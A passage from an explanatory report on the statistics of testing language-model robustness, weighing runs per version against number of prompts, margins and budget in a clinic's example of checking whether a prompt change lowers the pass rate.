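| 10 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 125 | 5,000 |

When prompts are freely available, one run per version needs the fewest outputs to estimate the average change with a given precision. Zhang, Cai and Chen object in *Beyond the Singular* that benchmarks with a single random sample per item ignore sampling variance. For an average over many items, however, an error bar based on the spread of the scores includes that variance, as NIST's account of generalized accuracy implies. A single run still leaves the tester without a same-prompt baseline. Two runs per version are enough to estimate one and add only about 100 outputs in this example, so two is a sensible minimum when there are plenty of prompts.

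New prompts can cost more than new runs, especially if doctors have to write the correct answers. Measuring excess disagreement avoids that expense because it needs no answer key, but it shows only whether answers changed, not whether they got worse. The clinic could also limit its claim to these 200 messages. The choice of messages would then add no uncertainty, so eight runs per version would give about the same precision as ten do for messages in general.

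Widening the margin to 5 points would reduce the number of outputs much more, from 4,000 to about 640, for the same power if the perturbation has no effect. With ten runs per version, that would cover only 32 messages, too few to represent a varied set of 12,000 well. The clinic would also have to accept up to 50 extra errors per 1,000 messages.

The objection is stronger for claims about individual prompts, which need far more runs, as the previous section showed. The clinic would need about 3,900 runs of each version of a message with a pass rate of 0.9 to show that the rate changes by less than 2 percentage points.

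A tester with a small budget can still publish a useful result. With one run per version of the 200 messages and the same measured drop, the interval would be about −4.0 to +2.6 points. That is too wide to support a 2-point margin, but it rules out a 5-point fall, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to pay for a larger test.
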